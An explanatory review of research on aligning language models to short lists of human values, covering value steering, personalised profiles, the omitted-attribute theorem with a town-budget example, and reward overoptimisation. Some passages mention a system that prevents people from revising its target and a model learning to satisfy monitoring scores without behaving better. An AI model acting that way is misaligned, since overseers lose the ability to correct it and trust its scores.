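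Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved, even when the prompt told them to reject benevolence strongly. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved a lot, though Gemma 3 was also the judge. Targets for two similar values had roughly additive effects, but targets for conflicting values interfered with each other. When the prompt asked for strong rejection of both conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other fell little or even rose. With five values at once, the result depended mostly on which value had a target of +2, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it.

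Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. They used the profiles to predict each group's most probable answer. A Schwartz profile raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 58.6% in Qwen3-32B, from 53.2% to 57.8% in Phi-4 and from 57.5% to 58.2% in GLM-4. However, the comparison prompt only named the group, while the profile drew on survey answers. Giving the model those answers directly would show whether summarising them as values helps.

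In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) build a target for each person and each question. The user fills in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which gives a score for each of 19 values. The researchers subtract the user's average from each score, so a positive result u means that the value matters more to this person than their other values do on average. When the user asks something, a language model rates the relevance r of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then targets the two values with the highest u × r.

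Suppose someone asks whether to take a better job far from an ageing parent:

| Value | Score u | Relevance r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Caring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Personal security | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The model is prompted to favour achievement and caring and to give security a low priority. But a score of −0.5 can come from someone who rated security 5 out of 6 and everything else slightly higher, so the system may play down something the user cares about a great deal.

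Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans on dilemmas in which two values conflict. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The match is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, counting only values relevant to the dilemma. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Match with profile | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
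|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| User's demographics in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Targeted values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Targeted values in the prompt, plus steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Targeted values in the prompt, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

A few well-chosen values did better than all 19. Steering without the targeted prompt reached 0.34, slightly less than the prompt alone, so in this study value directions were mainly useful as a supplement to prompting. The match was worst for self-enhancement values such as power and achievement, perhaps because assistants are trained to be cautious and prosocial.

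Human readers noticed a much smaller difference. They rated expression of the targeted values at 4.62 out of 6 in answers from the targeted prompt and 4.44 in unpersonalised answers. They did not rate it in the steered or fine-tuned answers, so the two highest figures in the table depend on a rater model whose scores have a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings.

The measure also misses any value that the relevance classifier overlooks, because the same classifier selects the target values and determines which values count in the evaluation. The study does not test whether the advice left users better off, since its stated aim is to match the priorities an answer expresses to the user's profile.

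### What happens to an omitted value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omitting even one thing people care about can be disastrous. The paper's model describes the world by L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, where the constraint function C also rises with each attribute. Every attribute has a lowest possible level. The system pursues, as far as it can, a target that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

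If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target.

Whether this is a disaster depends on whether, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, pursuing the target eventually lowers utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every choice of attributes in the target and every optimisation method. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without this condition, harm is not guaranteed for at least some targets.

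For example, suppose a town spends 12 million dollars a year on health care (h), schools (s) and clean water (w), and its residents' utility is ln h + ln s + ln w, with amounts in millions. The town starts with 2 million each for health care and schools and 8 million for water. It then hands the budget to a system whose target is ln h + ln s.

| Water | Health care and schools, each | Target | Residents' utility |
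|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 5.9995 | 3.58 | −3.32 |

At first the system does a lot of good, because the town was overspending on water. The best budget is 4 million for each service, but the target keeps rising beyond that point. Cutting water from a million dollars to a thousand raises the target by only 0.17 and lowers utility by 6.73. There is no limit to the loss as water spending approaches zero. (To put the example in the theorem's form, let the attributes be the logarithms of the three amounts.)

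The residents' utility is a sum, so unlike the cases of consent and desert, this failure does not require values to interact. But it requires diminishing returns. If utility were h + s + w, moving money between services would not change it, and omitting water would be harmless.

A list drawn from differences between people would be especially likely to omit clean water, since everyone wants it. Listing a value that covers clean water may not be enough either. Schwartz's list includes "security", but if the system's measure of security does not change when water is contaminated, the target still omits clean water in practice. Because values take so much information to define, a list can look complete and still have many such gaps.

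Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results also show how to limit the loss:

- **A floor under the omitted attribute.** If the law required at least 2 million dollars for water, the system would end with 5 million each for health care and schools. Utility would be 3.91, which is still better than at the start.
- **No effect on omitted attributes.** If the system has to keep water at 8 million and its target is accurate for the other two services, any gain in the target is a real gain. But in this town it could gain nothing, because health care and schools already have equal shares and the improvement has to come from water. A real system would also have to know which of countless unlisted things to leave alone.
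- **Regular revision of the target.** People can list whatever would currently benefit most from extra resources, let the system make a small change, and then revise the list. Health care and schools are the right choices at the start, and the guarantee of improvement ends when all three budgets reach 4 million. This works only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from revising the target.

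Combining the last two approaches means using a target that contains the most and least urgent attributes at each step. This leads to the best possible state if utility and the constraint have suitably regular shapes.

### How far to pursue an imperfect target

In the town, a system that stopped early would have done well even with a bad target. Researchers have since studied how far a system can optimise an imperfect target before the results get worse. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as a model moves further from its original behaviour to score higher on a learned reward model, its true quality first rises and then stalls or falls.

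Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data to this picture. Let M be the number of human comparisons behind the target, and let K be the KL divergence of the optimised model from the original, a measure of how far its choice of answers has moved. The average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward across answers and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of N answers corresponds to K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 8.0 for 8,192. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, and more data raises it slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people,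 the best achievable gain grew with √(ln M), as the theory predicts.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on the information a fixed target needs if an extremely capable system is to pursue it safely. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest probability that any particular outcome is attainable, and it arises because the target has to rank many fallback outcomes in case the best ones are unavailable. If safety requires an average value of 0.5, optimising an unrelated target gives about 0.01, and any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be astronomically larger, but nobody has measured these quantities.

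A profile of 19 scores takes up less than a hundred bytes, so it could never meet such a bound by itself. But what a language model has already learned about the meaning of "caring" also counts toward the bound, so the bound does not rule out a short list that such a model interprets.

Both papers also assume that the rewards of different answers or outcomes are independent, so learning how good one is gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption only by letting outcomes within a group share the same reward. If people's judgments depended on ten features that a system could already recognise, one comparison would be informative about many other cases, and a target could need far less data than these results suggest.

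An imperfect target does not always fail when it is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which is harmless to optimise because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on whether very large errors in the score are rarer than very large amounts of real value. If they are, the highest-scoring options are still good. If they are more common, the top scores increasingly come from errors, and optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

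A list of values is particularly prone to treating means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate state makes the system stay there and never reach the goal. Similarly, someone may score high on power through resources because money would let them retire early. A system that counted wealth as valuable in itself could keep advising them to work after they had enough to retire.

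### What a list of weights does not specify

Even a complete list of weighted values would not settle how to apply them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating values as features that a reward function adds up, partly because applying a value takes reasoning. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, an assistant has to work out what the other person is trying to do. Shortening a student's essay at her request is more helpful if she has to meet a word limit tonight than if she wants to learn to edit. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness does not distinguish the two cases. A language model may supply much of the missing understanding, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, but then its interpretation of helpfulness determines the answer.

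A weighted sum also cannot protect a right, such as a patient's right to refuse an operation, because a large enough gain in other values can always outweigh it. *VALUEFLOW* includes rights among its values, but puts them on the same scale from −2 to +2 as everything else. This gap is fairly easy to fill, and the target could still be short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention systems that keep some values within a fixed range while maximising others, or that give some values absolute priority.

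A weighted sum of values has trouble representing a choice between options that a person cannot rank, because it always scores one option higher or both the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security without political freedom. They think a good assistant would help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is better.

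A profile also describes only the person who filled in the questionnaire, although other people may bear the consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. The people who wrote the stories have a claim too, and one might give them a veto. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, a user who scores below their own average on caring may get advice that plays down caring. If that user asks whether to move a frail parent into a cheaper home, the advice may give less weight to the parent's interests because of the user's score.

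People with identical profiles can still disagree. Two people may give the same weight to compassion and personal freedom, but one supports assisted dying because it respects a patient's wishes, while the other fears that families will pressure the sick. They differ in what they expect to happen, or in what they think freedom requires. This may be one reason the profiles in *VALUEFLOW* reached a best average accuracy of only 58% to 59%, though the models may also have applied them badly.

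People's values also change. Suppose a young woman grew up in a village where girls rarely study, and scores high on conformity and low on self-direction. An assistant that follows her profile advises against university. If she had gone, she might have come to value self-direction over conformity and been glad of the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss using the preferences people would have if they were better informed, but point out that this does not settle cases where experience changes the values themselves. Repeating the questionnaire every year would record a change in her values, but not whether she had reflected, adapted to her circumstances, or absorbed the assistant's advice. The assistant's influence is a concern because, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn, answers tailored to a person's values are likely to be more persuasive.

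Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target, the standards appropriate to a system's role, and argue that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, they would include respecting the user's autonomy, admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, and refusing to harm others. Such standards address rights and other people's interests much better than a profile does. But a model still has to interpret them and work out what respecting autonomy means for the student, the patient and the young woman.

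### The defence of short targets

Someone who favours short targets can accept all these omissions and reply that no usable target is complete. A reward model with billions of weights also leaves things out, and nobody can tell what by looking at it. With 19 scores, users can see that an assistant recommended a risky job because it gave priority to stimulation, and correct that priority. One person can also answer 57 questions in a sitting, whereas training a separate reward model for everyone would take far more data.

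Models respond unevenly to intensity targets, and steering towards one value can affect others, so adjustment is less reliable than it looks. But a user can still request a specific change and check whether the next answer reflects it.

The theorem about omitted attributes applies to a system that pursues its target to the limit. Marklund and colleagues prove a result for weaker optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information a target is allowed to contain, some target within that limit improves on the starting point if the system pursues it gently enough. A particular list of values may not be such a target, but a target can be useful even if it is short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people are willing to trade off cost, quality and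 time.

Monitoring applies even less pressure if developers use value scores only to notice problems. A sudden rise in a score for dominance could prompt someone to read the conversation, and developers can still catch some problems with an incomplete list of values. But if developers train the model to keep its scores within an acceptable range, the scores become a target, and the model can learn to meet it without behaving better.

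A short value profile could personalise answers by choosing among those that a richer standard already permits. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's dilemmas suit this use because the instructions for generating them required both sides to be comparably defensible. For example, whether someone should favour a secure job or an exciting one may reasonably depend on their own priorities. Such conflicts occurred in a quarter of the requests for personal advice that the researchers found in a sample of 10,000 real chatbot queries. But some of those requests will have an indefensible side, such as getting ahead by taking credit for a colleague's work, and a high score for achievement gives no reason to rule it out.
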